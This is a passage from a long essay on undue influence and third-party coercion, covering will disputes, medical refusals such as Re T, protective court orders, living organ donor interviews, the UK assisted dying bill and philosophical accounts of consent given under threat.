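In many American states, a person challenging a will can shift the burden to the beneficiary, who must then rebut the claim of undue influence. Commonly, the challenger must first prove that the testator had a confidential relationship with the beneficiary, meaning one of trust or dependence, and that there were suspicious circumstances, such as secrecy or the beneficiary's help in preparing the will. According to Court News Ohio's *Third District*, Ohio requires only a confidential or fiduciary relationship.

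California's legislature has defined undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. Since 2014, its courts have had to consider four factors:

1. The victim's vulnerability, for example because of illness, isolation or dependence, and whether the other person knew or should have known about it.
2. The other person's apparent authority, for example as a relative, carer, lawyer or spiritual adviser.
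3. The tactics used. These include controlling the victim's medication, sleep or visitors, using affection or intimidation, and making changes in haste or in secret.
4. The fairness of the result, including how far it departs from what the victim had previously intended.

An unfair result is not enough by itself.

An Ohio court applied Ohio law in *In re Estate of Means* in July 2025, but the facts show how the California factors work. Johnston Means was in his nineties, with Parkinson's disease and severe hearing loss, and relied on his son Thomas for his daily needs. That made him vulnerable even though he was a retired lawyer who had specialized in estates and tax. Thomas had authority as a son and carer, and also held a power of attorney that let him act for his father in financial matters.

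In 2019 Johnston and his son Thomas consulted a law firm. The lawyers asked to speak to Johnston privately but never got the chance. They also advised him to discuss his plans with his other son, Daniel, who lived in Seattle. According to Thomas, Johnston then decided to write the will himself to save on fees. The lawyers didn't hear about the 2020 will until April 2021. Meanwhile, Thomas was taking money from his father's accounts. The probate court found that Johnston knew Thomas couldn't repay it, and that this pressured Johnston into adding a clause that forgave the debts.

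The result was a will that favored Thomas, although Johnston had treated his sons more or less equally since 1980. The appeals court agreed that the will was invalid. Thomas and his wife argued that Johnston had been competent and had wanted to reward Thomas for caring for him, but Thomas had the burden of proof and did not meet it.

He had also admitted improperly transferring $1.38 million to himself, so this was not a close case. In a closer case, the first two factors would not help a judge much, because they describe almost any son who looks after a father with Parkinson's. The third would distinguish Thomas from Rita Rea, whose mother's solicitor managed to see her client alone.

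### When the accuser is also a suspect

The person who challenges a will often stands to gain if it fails, and may also have put pressure on the testator. In *Anthony D. Walsh v. Timothy Allen Walsh*, a Tennessee case, Latona Joyce Walsh signed her home over to her son Anthony about four years before she died, made him her executor and put his name on her bank accounts. Shortly before her death she gave her other son, Timothy, power of attorney, and Anthony's name came off the accounts. Each son then accused the other of undue influence, and the trial judge agreed with both. Judge Thomas upheld that finding on appeal, so the home went back into the estate and passed under her 1991 will.

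The two brothers had fought over lifetime transfers, and the court could rely on a will made before any of the transfers. A bank has no such neutral document. If one son tells the bank that his brother is controlling their mother, it should take the warning seriously, but it would be unwise to give the son who complained control of her account.

The same problem is less obvious in *Karim*. Shanaz Karim, the claimant, was Sheila's former live-in carer and the main beneficiary of her 2012 will. Social services had earlier received numerous allegations that Karim was exploiting Sheila, but found them largely unsubstantiated. Less than two weeks after making the will, Sheila told her solicitor that she wanted Karim to have power of attorney. She said her doctor was reluctant to certify that she was free from pressure, because he feared someone was unduly influencing her. Clark later counted the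 doctor's fear against Quinn, as evidence that Sheila was easily influenced, but it was at least as much a reason to look closely at Karim. Clark had good grounds for preferring Karim's account, including unchallenged evidence from Sheila's friends and from a neighbor who had questioned Sheila for over an hour about an earlier agreement with Karim. But because Quinn was absent, nobody put the case against Karim.

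### Wills that defy expectations

American scholars have accused judges of using the doctrine of undue influence to enforce their own ideas about families. Melanie Leslie argued in *The Myth of Testamentary Freedom* (1996) that courts often uphold a will only if it provides for the people they think the testator had a moral duty to support. Ray Madoff similarly argued in *Unmasking Undue Influence* (1997) that the doctrine protects the family at the expense of people whose wishes are unusual.

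Their best-known example is *In re Will of Moses*, which the Mississippi Supreme Court decided in 1969. Fannie Moses, a widow, left almost everything to her lover, Clarence Holland, who was 15 years younger and had also acted as her attorney. Another lawyer drew up the will, and a dissenting judge pointed out that nothing in the record showed Holland knew about it. The majority still presumed undue influence, and held that the other lawyer's help didn't rebut the presumption because he had written down what she wanted without discussing why she preferred Holland to her blood relatives. The court probably would not have expected that discussion if she had left everything to a husband.

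The standard lists of suspicious circumstances make this kind of reasoning easy. In the American Law Institute's restatement of the law of wills, one factor for courts to consider is whether a reasonable person would regard the gift as unnatural, unjust or unfair. Even when a court upholds an unconventional will, defending it can be expensive. Russell Tank of South Dakota left everything to a neighbor rather than to his four adult children. According to Justia's *In re Estate Of Tank*, the state's supreme court agreed that the children had no case on capacity or delusion but revived one of their undue influence claims.

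None of this shows how often judges decide wrongly. Leslie and Madoff worked from decided cases, which are a small and unusual sample of wills. A surprising will may really be more likely to result from pressure, and a court that ignored a will's contents altogether would lose some of its best evidence.

The best reply to the criticism is that a judge can compare a will with the testator's own past wishes rather than with what families in general ought to do. California's fourth factor partly works this way. In *Means*, the 2020 will was suspicious because Johnston had treated his sons equally for 40 years. In *Karim*, the court used the same approach to protect a carer, and it treated the removal of an old friend from the will as a warning sign. Neither woman was a blood relative, so the court was not simply favoring family.

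Judging Fannie Moses's will by her own standards wouldn't have saved it, because the gift to Holland departed from her earlier will of 1957, which mainly favored her sister. People fall in love and fall out with their relatives, and a will changed for those reasons looks much like one changed under pressure. An unexpected will is a good reason to investigate how it came about, but the decision to honor it should depend mostly on what the beneficiary did. Quinn cut Sheila off from her friends and sat beside her while she gave her instructions. Nobody showed that Holland had done anything similar, so the Mississippi court should probably have upheld the will.

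## Testing a patient's consent or refusal

Unlike a judge in a will dispute, a doctor who doubts a patient's decision can usually question the person who made it, because she is still alive. But if she refuses treatment and then loses consciousness, the doctors have to decide without her help whether the refusal was really hers. If they decide wrongly, they may let her die because of something a relative wanted, or force on her a treatment she had a right to refuse.

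English law gives an adult with capacity the right to refuse any treatment, for good reasons, bad reasons or none, even if she will die without it. Her relatives have no power to consent or refuse for her, although hospital staff have often assumed they do. A relative who wants to control her treatment therefore has to influence her decision.

### The refused transfusion

The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992). Miss T was about 20 and 34 weeks pregnant when she was in a road accident on 1 July 1992. Three days later she went into hospital with severe chest pain and what proved to be pneumonia. Staff gave her oxygen and repeated doses of pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusions. Her father rejected the faith, and when the couple separated, a court gave the mother custody but forbade her to raise Miss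 T as a Jehovah's Witness. The mother largely tried to do so anyway. Miss T never joined the faith, and by 1992 she was living with her boyfriend, which the faith disapproves of.

On the Sunday afternoon, her mother spent some time alone with her. When a nurse came in at five o'clock, Miss T said she didn't want a blood transfusion, though nobody had suggested one. The nurse thought this strange but reassured her and didn't pursue it. That night Miss T went into labor, and her mother was alone with her again in the ambulance that took her a few hundred yards to the maternity unit. Soon after they arrived, Miss T told a midwife that she didn't want blood. She asked a doctor whether he could use other things, "like sugar solutions". He replied that he could, though they carried oxygen less well, and that a Caesarean didn't often require a transfusion. She then signed a refusal form that nobody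 had read to her or explained.

The baby was stillborn, and Miss T developed an abscess on her lung. By Monday night she was in intensive care. The consultant there would have given her blood without hesitation but felt bound by what she had said. Her father and boyfriend went to court. Ward J took a doctor's evidence by telephone and ruled, at half past one on Thursday morning, that the hospital could lawfully give her a transfusion.

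Ward J held a full hearing on the Friday, by which time the doctor had changed his evidence and no longer thought Miss T had been confused. The judge now found that she had had capacity. He also found that her mother had influenced her, but not unduly. He still allowed the transfusions, because Miss T had never decided to refuse blood even if she would die without it. Staff had told her that she was unlikely to need a transfusion and had misled her about the alternatives. Her father was sure that she would take blood rather than die.

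The Court of Appeal upheld the result. Two of the three judges, Lord Donaldson and Butler-Sloss LJ, also said there was abundant evidence that the mother's influence had made the refusal invalid.

### Whether she means what she says

Lord Donaldson used the case to advise doctors to ask, "does the patient really mean what he says". The patient may be saying it to avoid conflict or to satisfy someone else, or may have faced so much persuasion that he can no longer decide for himself. Strong persuasion is acceptable as long as the decision is still the patient's own.

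He thought two factors could be crucial. One is the strength of the patient's will, since someone who is exhausted, in pain or depressed is less able to resist. The other is the patient's relationship to the persuader. A parent or spouse may have much more influence than anyone else, especially if they use religious arguments. He added that such a relationship should alert doctors to the possibility, and "no more", of undue influence.

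Staughton LJ, the third judge, disliked asking whether a decision was voluntary. He said that every decision is voluntary unless someone compels it, and that most patients who agree to an operation do so under a surgeon's influence. His test was whether someone else's influence had led the patient to abandon what she wanted, and was strong enough to count as undue in law. This test is close to circular, and he admitted he could offer nothing more precise. Lord Donaldson's two factors are more useful on a ward, because staff can see how ill a patient is and who has been visiting her.

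The evidence against the mother was mostly timing. Miss T had raised the subject of transfusions twice without prompting, each time just after being alone with her mother. What they talked about is unknown, because Miss T was never able to say and her mother, though a party to the case, chose not to give evidence. The timing makes it very likely that the mother brought up transfusions, but it is weaker evidence that she overpowered her daughter's will rather than reminded her of beliefs she still partly held. The hospital's notes described Miss T as a former Witness who kept some of the faith's beliefs, and she maintained her refusal in front of her father and boyfriend, who would surely have supported her if she had wanted to withdraw it.

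Ward J's reason for allowing the transfusions was therefore safer than the Court of Appeal's. He accepted that the patient meant what she said and considered what she was refusing. Her question about sugar solutions suggests that she hoped to avoid blood and survive.

The nurse who thought the announcement strange could easily have asked Miss T, after her mother left, what she would want if only blood could save her. Later that night, labor and the drugs would have made her answer less reliable, and by Tuesday she was sedated on a ventilator.

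If doctors have real doubts about a refusal and the patient's life is at risk, Lord Donaldson said, they should go to court at once and not leave it to the family. Staughton LJ explained that a hospital would want a ruling because a surgeon is liable for damages either for ignoring a valid refusal or for letting a patient come to harm by obeying an invalid one. He could find no authority that acting in good faith would protect the surgeon. In Ontario, a court had upheld an award of $20,000 to a Jehovah's Witness who was given blood to save her life while she was unconscious and carrying a card that refused it.

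### A form changed at a nurse's request

Ten years later, in *Mrs U v Centre for Reproductive Medicine* (2002), the Court of Appeal considered pressure from medical staff. Mr U had had a vasectomy before he met his wife. They wanted a child, so in September 2000 a doctor in Bristol surgically removed some of his sperm for fertility treatment. The day before the operation, he signed a form that let his wife use the sperm if he died, and he told her, "If I die you can have my baby still."

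The clinic objected in principle to using a dead man's sperm, though the law allowed it. The regulator had told clinics not to restrict what clients chose on the form, since another clinic might be willing to carry out their wishes. But on 25 October, two days before Mrs U was due to begin her part of the treatment, a senior nurse, Ms Hinks, asked Mr U to change his answer. The couple had come to discuss the treatment plan and had no warning of the request. Ms Hinks didn't say that the treatment would stop if he refused, but Mrs U got the impression that it would at least be paused. He crossed out his earlier choice and initialled the change. The treatment failed, and in January 2001 he died unexpectedly after an asthma attack.

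His widow argued that he had changed the form under undue influence. The trial judge, Butler-Sloss, had sat in *Re T*. She found that the pressure on him "must have been considerable", but she could not accept that it had overborne the will of an able, educated man of 47 in good health. The Court of Appeal agreed. The couple had been shocked but not angry, they hadn't asked for time to think, and they had said nothing about the form when they returned a month later to sign others. The clinic was therefore allowed to let the sperm perish.

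### What separates the two cases

Lord Donaldson's two factors explain much of the difference. Miss T was seriously ill and drugged with pethidine, and the person trying to persuade her was her mother. Mr U was well, and Ms Hinks was a member of the clinic's staff. But his relationship with the clinic made him vulnerable, because the couple believed she could delay a treatment they badly wanted. Pattinson (2002), in *Undue Influence in the Context of Medical Treatment*, points out that Mr U saw a disadvantage in refusing but none in agreeing, because he didn't expect to die. An intelligent man might well give way in those circumstances to avoid trouble.

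Mr U had a month to change his mind, which is probably the best argument for letting his decision stand. Pattinson answers that it made sense for him to wait until the clinic no longer had power over the treatment. That is plausible, but he might also have done nothing because he had accepted the change and stopped thinking about it.

The judges acknowledged that the consequences of each ruling also mattered. If a court sets aside an unconscious patient's refusal of blood, doctors can give the treatment because it is an emergency. If the court had set aside Mr U's change of mind, it would have had to revive his earlier consent, because storing his sperm without it was a crime. The Court of Appeal said judges should be slow to find undue influence when doing so would give a clinic a consent it otherwise lacked.

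Lord Donaldson had said just as openly in *Re T* that doctors should resolve any doubt in favor of preserving life, and that a more serious decision requires greater capacity. His rule about doubt is for cases where doctors can't find out whether a refusal is valid. It doesn't depend on Miss T having been under more pressure because she might die. There is a good case for the rule, since a patient who receives blood against her will can still complain afterwards. A devout Jehovah's Witness might reply that this assumes her life matters more than her salvation, which she disputes.

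The value of the outcome also affects which decisions anyone examines. Suppose Miss T's father had been alone with her that afternoon, and she had then said she would accept blood after all. She would have been just as ill and drugged, and the parent at her bedside would still have had strong views about her religion. It's hard to imagine the hospital asking a court whether she meant it. Doctors are most likely to worry about pressure when they disagree with the patient. That is partly reasonable, because accepting recommended treatment usually does less harm than refusing it, but it leaves little protection for an exhausted cancer patient who accepts another round of chemotherapy because her children can't bear her to stop.

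Pattinson argues that the law should be stricter with medical staff. If a patient made a large gift to her doctor, the doctor would have to justify it, yet Mrs U had to prove that the nurse had unduly influenced her husband. Pattinson wants courts to presume undue influence if a medical adviser pressed a patient towards the decision the patient then made, and the patient needed persuading for some reason other than misunderstanding the medical facts. A clinic could rebut the presumption with clear evidence, such as proof that the patient had independent advice and knew where else to go. Butler-Sloss found Mrs U's case finely balanced, so the clinic would probably have lost under Pattinson's rule.

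The comparison with gifts is strong, even though the clinic gained nothing from Mr U's change of mind, a point the Court of Appeal relied on. Ms Hinks was promoting her clinic's ethical policy, and people can abuse a position of trust for a cause as well as for money. But Pattinson's rule might apply too broadly. A doctor who pleads with a Jehovah's Witness to accept blood is also pressing a patient who understands the medicine and objects for another reason. If the patient gave in, the rule could require the doctor to prove that her consent was genuine before relying on it, even though Lord Donaldson expressly allowed doctors to try to change a patient's mind.

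### Orders that protect a person's choice

A ruling like the one in *Re T* settles only one treatment decision, so it doesn't help much if the pressure will continue when the patient goes home. The High Court's power to protect adults who have capacity but can't choose freely extends beyond a single treatment decision. Munby J described this power most fully in *A Local Authority v MA & Ors* (2005), the case about a young woman known as SA.

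SA was about to turn 18. She was profoundly deaf and used British Sign Language, which neither of her parents understood. The local authority feared that her family would take her to Pakistan and marry her to a stranger against her wishes. A psychologist found that she understood what marriage was and had the capacity to marry. She wanted an arranged marriage and expected her parents to find the man, but she wanted to approve him herself and go on living in her home city. She couldn't grasp that immigration law might keep a husband out of the country.

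Munby J ordered her parents not to threaten her, use violence against her or stop her from talking to her solicitor without them. He didn't decide whether or whom she should marry, but her parents could not take her abroad or arrange a wedding unless she had first agreed in writing, after someone had explained the document to her in sign language. Any bridegroom had to promise in writing to live with her in her home city and to let her return there within four months of the wedding, whether or not he could enter the country himself. He also had to let a British official interview her alone during those four months to ask whether she wanted to go home.

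Almost all of these orders restrict other people. Munby J said that protecting SA was a means to the more important end of letting her exercise her own right to marry. He also held that a judge can act on a reasonable belief that someone is under coercion while the court finds out whether it's true. He relied on a 2004 case in which relatives may have been holding a young English resident in Bangladesh to force her into marriage. Singer J accepted that she might be perfectly content, but he made orders meant to get her a meeting with an official at the British High Commission, where she might feel able to say what she wanted.

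The Court of Appeal endorsed Munby J's approach in *DL*, the 2012 case about the man in his fifties who lived with his elderly parents. The UK Human Rights Blog reports that, on the assumed facts, he controlled who could visit them, tried to make his father sign over the house and pressed his mother to move into a care home against her wishes. The local authority obtained injunctions against him. 39 Essex Chambers quotes the court's description of the proper approach as "facilitative, rather than dictatorial", and compares it to finding an interpreter for diners who can't read the menu in a Japanese restaurant, rather than ordering for them. Any order must also be necessary and proportionate. Davis LJ warned local authorities that adults are entitled to be eccentric, obstinate and irrational.

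The approach is harder to follow when the person doesn't want help. According to suesspiciousminds' *We're only making plans for Nigel*, a post on a legal blog, the parents in *DL* had neither asked for protection nor wanted it. They may have been too frightened of their son to accept it, or they may have loved him and preferred his bullying to losing him. An order that makes him behave can be justified in either case, because it leaves them free to decide whether to keep living with him.

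Orders that separate people are more difficult. Mental Health Law Online's *Wakefield Metropolitan District Council v FH* (2025) records that in 2024 the High Court barred an abusive husband from removing his wife from her care home, and from having direct contact with her unless a third party was there to support it. She had the capacity to decide where to live and whom to see. Garden Court Chambers' *Southend-on-Sea Borough Council v Mr Meyers* (2019) describes a more drastic order. Hayden J kept Mr Meyers, who also had capacity, from going back to live with his son, because of evidence that doing so would put Mr Meyers's life at risk. In a 2024 case described in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The inherent jurisdiction*, a judge had to consider whether to keep compelling a 29-year-old woman to live apart from her father.

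In *DL*, the Court of Appeal had left room for orders like these by refusing to limit the power to a temporary breathing space. A period apart may be the only way to find out what someone wants when nobody is controlling her. But if she is safe, has had time to think and still asks to go home, an order that keeps her away protects her from the result of her choice rather than restoring her ability to choose. Parliament decided not to protect adults who have capacity in this way.

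A doctor who suspects that a relative is controlling a patient can't make such orders and will seldom need a court to make them. *The great safety net*, an article for clinicians on the High Court's power, treats that power as a last resort.

### Interviewing organ donors alone

The High Court becomes involved only when someone is already worried, but living organ donors in the UK go through a routine check. Many of them give a kidney to a relative who is seriously ill, so the family may have a strong reason to pressure them, and donors may also put pressure on themselves. The Human Tissue Authority, which regulates donation, must approve the transplant before surgeons can operate. An assessor from outside the transplant team interviews the donor and the recipient, both separately and together, and reports any sign of coercion or payment.

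Around a thousand people a year donate an organ in this way, and the regulator turns down very few. The low number of refusals doesn't show that coercion is rare or that the assessors miss it, because reluctant donors can drop out earlier, when they first talk to the hospital's own staff. A relative who knows about the interview may also be less inclined to threaten the donor.

The House of Lords declined to require banks or solicitors to ask questions like these because it thought them too intrusive and inconclusive. An interview with a donor may well be inconclusive too, but it is easier to justify because there are far fewer donors than guarantors and a donor can't get a kidney back. The questions are also less insulting to donors, because every donor has to answer them and already expects weeks of tests.

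Privacy helps a reluctant donor only if she can also refuse safely. If her brother learns that she told the assessor she didn't want to go ahead, she may face the family's anger anyway. Some transplant teams therefore tell the family only that she isn't a suitable donor. As critics object, this misleads the patient who needs the kidney, but without such an excuse a reluctant donor may tell the assessor that she is happy to go ahead.

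### Coercion and assisted dying

Parliament has spent two years arguing over whether a similar check could work for people who ask for help to die. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have applied to adults in England and Wales who had capacity and less than six months to live. Nugent (2026) describes its main steps in *UK End of Life Bill*. The person would have needed a "clear, settled and informed wish" to die, reached without coercion or pressure. Two doctors would have assessed the request at least seven days apart. If both approved, a review panel would have considered the case, and the person would then normally have had to wait another 14 days.

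The House of Commons passed the assisted dying bill in 2025 by 23 votes. It ran out of time in the House of Lords in April 2026, after a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). The Labour MP Lauren Edwards introduced it again on 17 June (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*), and the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September. Opponents were worried about the coercion of vulnerable people, among other things, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists thought too many questions about safeguarding people with mental illness were unanswered (Associated Press, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England*). Mullock, a health-law professor, considers the debate far from over (2026, *Comment*).

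In 2025 a House of Lords committee examined whether doctors can detect coercion. The answer depends partly on the kind of coercion. The bill's waiting periods would have helped someone whose family had rushed her into a decision, much as a day or two's delay might have helped Donald Odorizzi, the teacher who resigned after a night without sleep. They would have helped a woman less if she went home from each appointment with a husband who wanted her to die. Two doctors and a panel would not be three separate safeguards if she gave each of them the answer he had taught her.

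Proposals to make doctors interview the patient in private would have addressed part of this problem. Private interviews would have given her a chance to speak, as they do for organ donors, and spared doctors the awkwardness of singling out a husband and asking him to leave. But she might still have been too frightened to speak.

Subtler pressure is also harder to define. Many dying people worry about being a burden. In Oregon, where assisted dying has been legal since 1997, doctors report the concerns of patients who die under the law. The state's annual reports show that in recent years more than 40% of these patients were concerned about burdening their family or carers, though loss of autonomy was a much more common concern. Relatives may have made some of these patients feel like a burden, while others may have felt that way despite their family's protests. The figures don't separate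 the two groups. They also come from doctors who had agreed to the request, so they are a poor way to find coercion that those doctors missed.

In 2004 the English judge Hedley J considered this worry in the case of a woman with an incurable brain disease whose husband was arranging to take her to Switzerland to die. He said, in a passage that the High Court later quoted in SA's case, that "undue concern for the burden that her condition imposed on others" could be evidence against her capacity. He found that she had made her own decision, and he lifted the injunction against her travelling. He didn't explain how much concern would be undue. A wish to spare one's children is an ordinary motive, and people act on it in their wills without anyone doubting that they mean it. It becomes more worrying if the children have encouraged it, or if better care would make the patient want to live.

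Supporters of the bill can fairly point out that some such patients now travel to Switzerland and others plan to end their own lives. Nugent's wife, who was dying of cancer, prepared to take her own life if she needed to, and he writes that she lived much better once she knew she could. She died naturally. A legal procedure would at least have required someone to check such a decision for coercion, though it might also have made death easier to arrange for a family that wanted it. The law already allows a similar risk when patients refuse treatment. A woman who stops dialysis may die within weeks, and unless something makes her doctor suspicious, nobody has to see her alone first.

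## Whether one may act on a request known to be coerced

Suppose the woman who wants to move her savings gets a moment alone with the bank clerk. She says her partner will beat her if the money isn't in his account by tonight, and she asks the clerk to send it. Knowing about the threat doesn't settle what the clerk should do, because if the bank refuses, the woman still has to go home to him.

In *Consent Under Pressure*, Millum (2013) examines this problem with invented cases. In *Tattoo*, a man threatens to beat a woman up unless she gets a tattoo at a particular parlor. The tattooist has no particular interest in tattooing her, but he can't prevent the beating otherwise. She doesn't want a tattoo but prefers one to a beating, so she explains the situation and asks him to go ahead. Millum thinks the tattooist does nothing wrong if he agrees, and may even have a duty to agree.

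In *Cash transfer*, a man threatens to beat a woman up unless she gives $500 to someone else. The recipient doesn't know about the threat and hides the cash in his mattress. After the woman escapes from the man, she asks for the money back. Millum thinks the recipient clearly ought to return it, because she never validly agreed to give it away.

Both women gave in to the threat of a beating. But the tattooist has to decide while the threat still stands, whereas the man with the mattress can return the $500 without putting anyone in danger. A bank might similarly have good reason to send a frightened customer's money even though her partner has no right to keep it.

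### Three payments and one threat

Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, compares three payments. In *Coercion*, Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy unless Goodguy pays him. In *Bystander*, Badguy makes the same threat but demands that the money go to someone uninvolved. In *Bodyguard*, Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy, who hires a bodyguard. Goodguy pays because of the threat in all three cases, yet the bodyguard has a right to his fee and Badguy has no right to the money. Enoch is less certain about the bystander, but he thinks one who doesn't know about the threat is more like the bodyguard.

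These verdicts are puzzling if threats simply cancel consent, because Goodguy either agreed to pay or he didn't, no matter who receives the money. Enoch thinks the puzzle matters widely because people make many agreements under some injustice that the other party didn't cause. If any such injustice cancelled consent, hardly any real agreement would be valid.

*Bodyguard* also shows why a bank shouldn't refuse every request that results from a threat. A woman may ask for an account her partner can't see, or for cash for a hotel room, entirely because he has threatened her. She is trying to get away from him, and a refusal would help him. The clerk therefore needs to know whether the request gives her partner what he demanded or protects her from him.

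### Whether her consent still counts

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer argued in 2010 that consent can be valid even if a third party coerced it. Millum quotes their main example, *Pimp*. A man tells a woman that he will beat her up unless she earns $500 that evening. She therefore offers to have sex with a client for $100, and he accepts. Miller and Wertheimer say that, whatever else people think of the client, they don't think he is guilty of rape. They hold that her consent is valid even if the client knows about the threat.

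Mallary, Gert and Culver made a similar argument in 1986 about a patient whose husband was coercing her. They compared his coercion to the pain of appendicitis, because both give the patient a strong reason to consent to treatment and the doctor is not responsible for either.

The comparison is reasonable if the doctor can do nothing about the husband. But as Millum points out, the client in *Pimp* could give the woman the $100 he has to spend on sex. He may not be obliged to, but if he knows about the threat and will pay only for sex, he is using the threat against her himself. A client who doesn't know about it may be blameless, as the man who hid the $500 was, but that doesn't show that her consent is valid.

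On Millum's own view, a threat invalidates consent if it is both illegitimate and strong enough to control the victim's decision. The person threatening her has in effect made a decision that was hers to make, so her consent is invalid no matter who receives it. Millum's example of pressure too weak to invalidate consent is a 16-year-old who joins a medical study because his mother will be mad if he doesn't. Legitimate pressure doesn't invalidate consent either, and it may include a family's warning that they will stop caring for a depressed man at home unless he tries the treatment his psychiatrist recommends.

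Millum nevertheless thinks a recipient may act on invalid consent if doing so is a "reasonable joint decision", in which the recipient and the victim each take the other's point of view as seriously as their own. In *Bike sale*, a man threatens to beat a woman unless she sells her bike for $100. The buyer needs a bike to get to work and can't afford to give $100 away. The woman would most like the buyer to give her the money, but she would prefer a sale to a beating. The buyer would most like to buy the bike, but he would rather walk away than give her the money. It would be unreasonable to expect her to take the beating or the buyer to give her the money, so they should agree on the sale.

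Under the same test, the recipient may not go ahead in *Pimp without pay*. A man threatens to beat a woman unless she has sex with another man, but he will assume they have had sex if they go into a private room together. Millum thinks the other man should go into the room with her and do nothing more. If he has sex with her when he could easily help, he is coercing her as well, since he is in effect threatening to leave her to the beating.

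Kiener (2022), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, objects that Millum gives the recipient's interests the wrong role. In *Manipulation*, the woman manipulates the tattooist into tattooing her to save herself from a beating, even though someone will kill him if he does. This is plainly not a reasonable joint decision, but Kiener argues that the tattooist doesn't wrong her by giving her the tattoo, and that she has instead wronged him. The danger to the tattooist affects how much she may ask of him, not whether he respects her wishes.

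Kiener also thinks Millum's joint decision is valid consent under another name, since it requires the coerced woman's request and gives the tattooist permission. Millum partly anticipates this objection, allowing that one could call her consent in *Tattoo* valid without changing what the tattooist may do. He prefers to call it invalid because she still gets a tattoo against her wishes, and would be better off if the threat disappeared before the tattooist started.

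Enoch disputes Millum's claim that the person making the threat takes over the victim's decision. A victim who gives in may later be proud that he chose the safest course for everyone, which would make no sense if the decision hadn't been his own. Courts gave up the "overborne will" theory for much the same reason.

### What the recipient owes her

Several philosophers look instead at how the recipient treats the victim. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds that the victim's consent is valid if she can choose among all the options the recipient has a duty to offer, and he adds no autonomy-reducing option that he has a duty not to offer. The tattooist meets this standard because he has nothing better to offer. The man in *Pimp without pay* fails it if he doesn't offer to pretend.

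The hardest case for Gerver is a threat that the victim can escape just by consenting. In *Consenting Under Coercion*, Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) imagine that a man will kill a woman unless she consents to sex with a second man, who promises not to act on her consent. The second man has offered her everything he should, so Gerver's account seems to make her consent valid, but only as long as he doesn't act on it. Bajaj and Tomlin compare this to telling a friend that he may borrow your car on Tuesday so long as he doesn't borrow it on Tuesday. Gerver agrees that the second man has no permission, but Bajaj and Tomlin reply that her account doesn't explain why.

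Kiener distinguishes consent "obtained by" coercion, which is invalid, from consent "merely motivated by" coercion, which is valid. A recipient obtains consent by coercion in any of three ways:

- He makes the threat himself or helps someone else make it.
- He exploits the threat to get something that even the coercer didn't demand. A tattooist who charges a desperate woman five times the normal price has her valid consent to the tattoo but not to the price.
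- He denies her a way out that would have spared her both the threatened harm and the thing she agreed to, at no unreasonable cost to anyone. Kiener's example is a tattooist who could end the threat with one phone call, because the coercer is his biggest fan, but won't make it.

The original tattooist does none of these things, so Kiener thinks her consent to the tattoo is valid.

The third way doesn't require the recipient to know about the threat. In *Neglect*, an uncle coerces his niece into donating a kidney to her cousin. The surgeon should have noticed the coercion but doesn't, so he never speaks to her alone or offers to tell the family that she is incompatible. Kiener considers her consent invalid. The philosopher David Owens had argued that coercion can invalidate a promise only if the person receiving the promise made the threat or knew about it. Kiener's view is closer to the rule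 for English banks, which can lose a guarantee if they fail to make inquiries they should have made. It also supports interviewing living organ donors alone.

Kiener tests his view on a case he finds difficult, *Envelope*. A man receives a note with a stranger's online banking password and an invitation to log in, along with a video of her writing it at gunpoint. She has already escaped, and he has no way to contact her. He obviously may not log in, but it is hard to say what he did wrong before that to make her consent invalid. Kiener answers that the man could easily have spared her by leaving the account alone, so her consent becomes invalid at the moment he logs in. Kiener compares this to King Midas, whose food became inedible as he touched it because it turned to gold. For anyone who finds this odd, he offers an alternative view that her consent was invalid from the start and the man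 could restore it only by acting in a way that helped her.

Enoch agrees with Kiener's verdicts but thinks *Envelope* exposes a gap. Kiener says when consent is valid towards one person and not another, but doesn't explain how the same consent can be both valid and invalid. The alternative version keeps her consent from depending on later events, but it gives up much of the claim that the recipient's conduct, rather than the threat, invalidates consent.

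### What she would choose if she could control the recipient

Dougherty tries to explain third-party coercion with two principles. One is the Complaint Principle, which underlies the earlier nightclub cases that separated threats from legitimate pressure. Under this principle, a legitimate complaint about the pressure normally makes consent invalid, even if the pressure came from someone other than the person receiving the consent.

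By itself, this principle gives what Dougherty considers the wrong answer in *Crockery Dilemma*. A bully threatens to smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander can't stop him, and she asks the bystander to smash the teapot. Dougherty thinks most people would say that she has simply consented, rather than that the bystander may act without valid consent, as a doctor may treat a patient who is too drunk to consent. The Authorization Principle therefore makes an exception, under which her consent is valid if she sincerely authorizes the bystander to act for her in circumstances that the bystander can't control. If she could direct the bystander's actions herself, she would choose to have the teapot smashed.

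In *Third-Party Acquiescence*, the bully will smash the victim's glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. Asking is enough to save the glasses, so she doesn't want the stranger to pinch her, and he must not. At the bank, it could matter whether the woman's partner ordered her only to ask for the transfer or to get the money. If she only had to ask, the clerk can refuse and she can truthfully tell her partner that she tried. If she had to get the money, a refusal may leave her facing the beating.

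Bajaj and Tomlin object that people don't normally have to want what they consent to. A man who answers "If you must" when a visitor asks to come in has consented, though he would prefer the visitor to stay outside. They see no reason to require a sincere request from a victim of coercion. Kiener adds a case in which the tattooist could satisfy the coercer with a smaller tattoo, but only by suffering severe injury himself. The victim would choose the smaller tattoo if she controlled the tattooist. He offers only the larger one, which wouldn't injure him, and she accepts. Kiener thinks her consent is valid although the tattooist isn't doing what she would most like him to do.

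Dougherty admits that a principle with an exception is inelegant, but argues that this exception has its own justification. Someone who has done what the coerced person asked, and couldn't have given her any more control, has a good answer to her complaint. This argument is persuasive for *Crockery Dilemma*. Kiener's case suggests that the recipient doesn't have to do everything she would choose, as long as he offers her all the help he reasonably can.

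### Whether the recipient still wrongs her

Bajaj and Tomlin object to all the views that call the consent fully valid. Suppose a man will kill a woman unless she has sex with a second man, who overhears the threat. She agrees, and there is no other way to save her life. They think the second man acts permissibly in having sex with her, but that calling the sex fully consensual would be mistaken and insulting.

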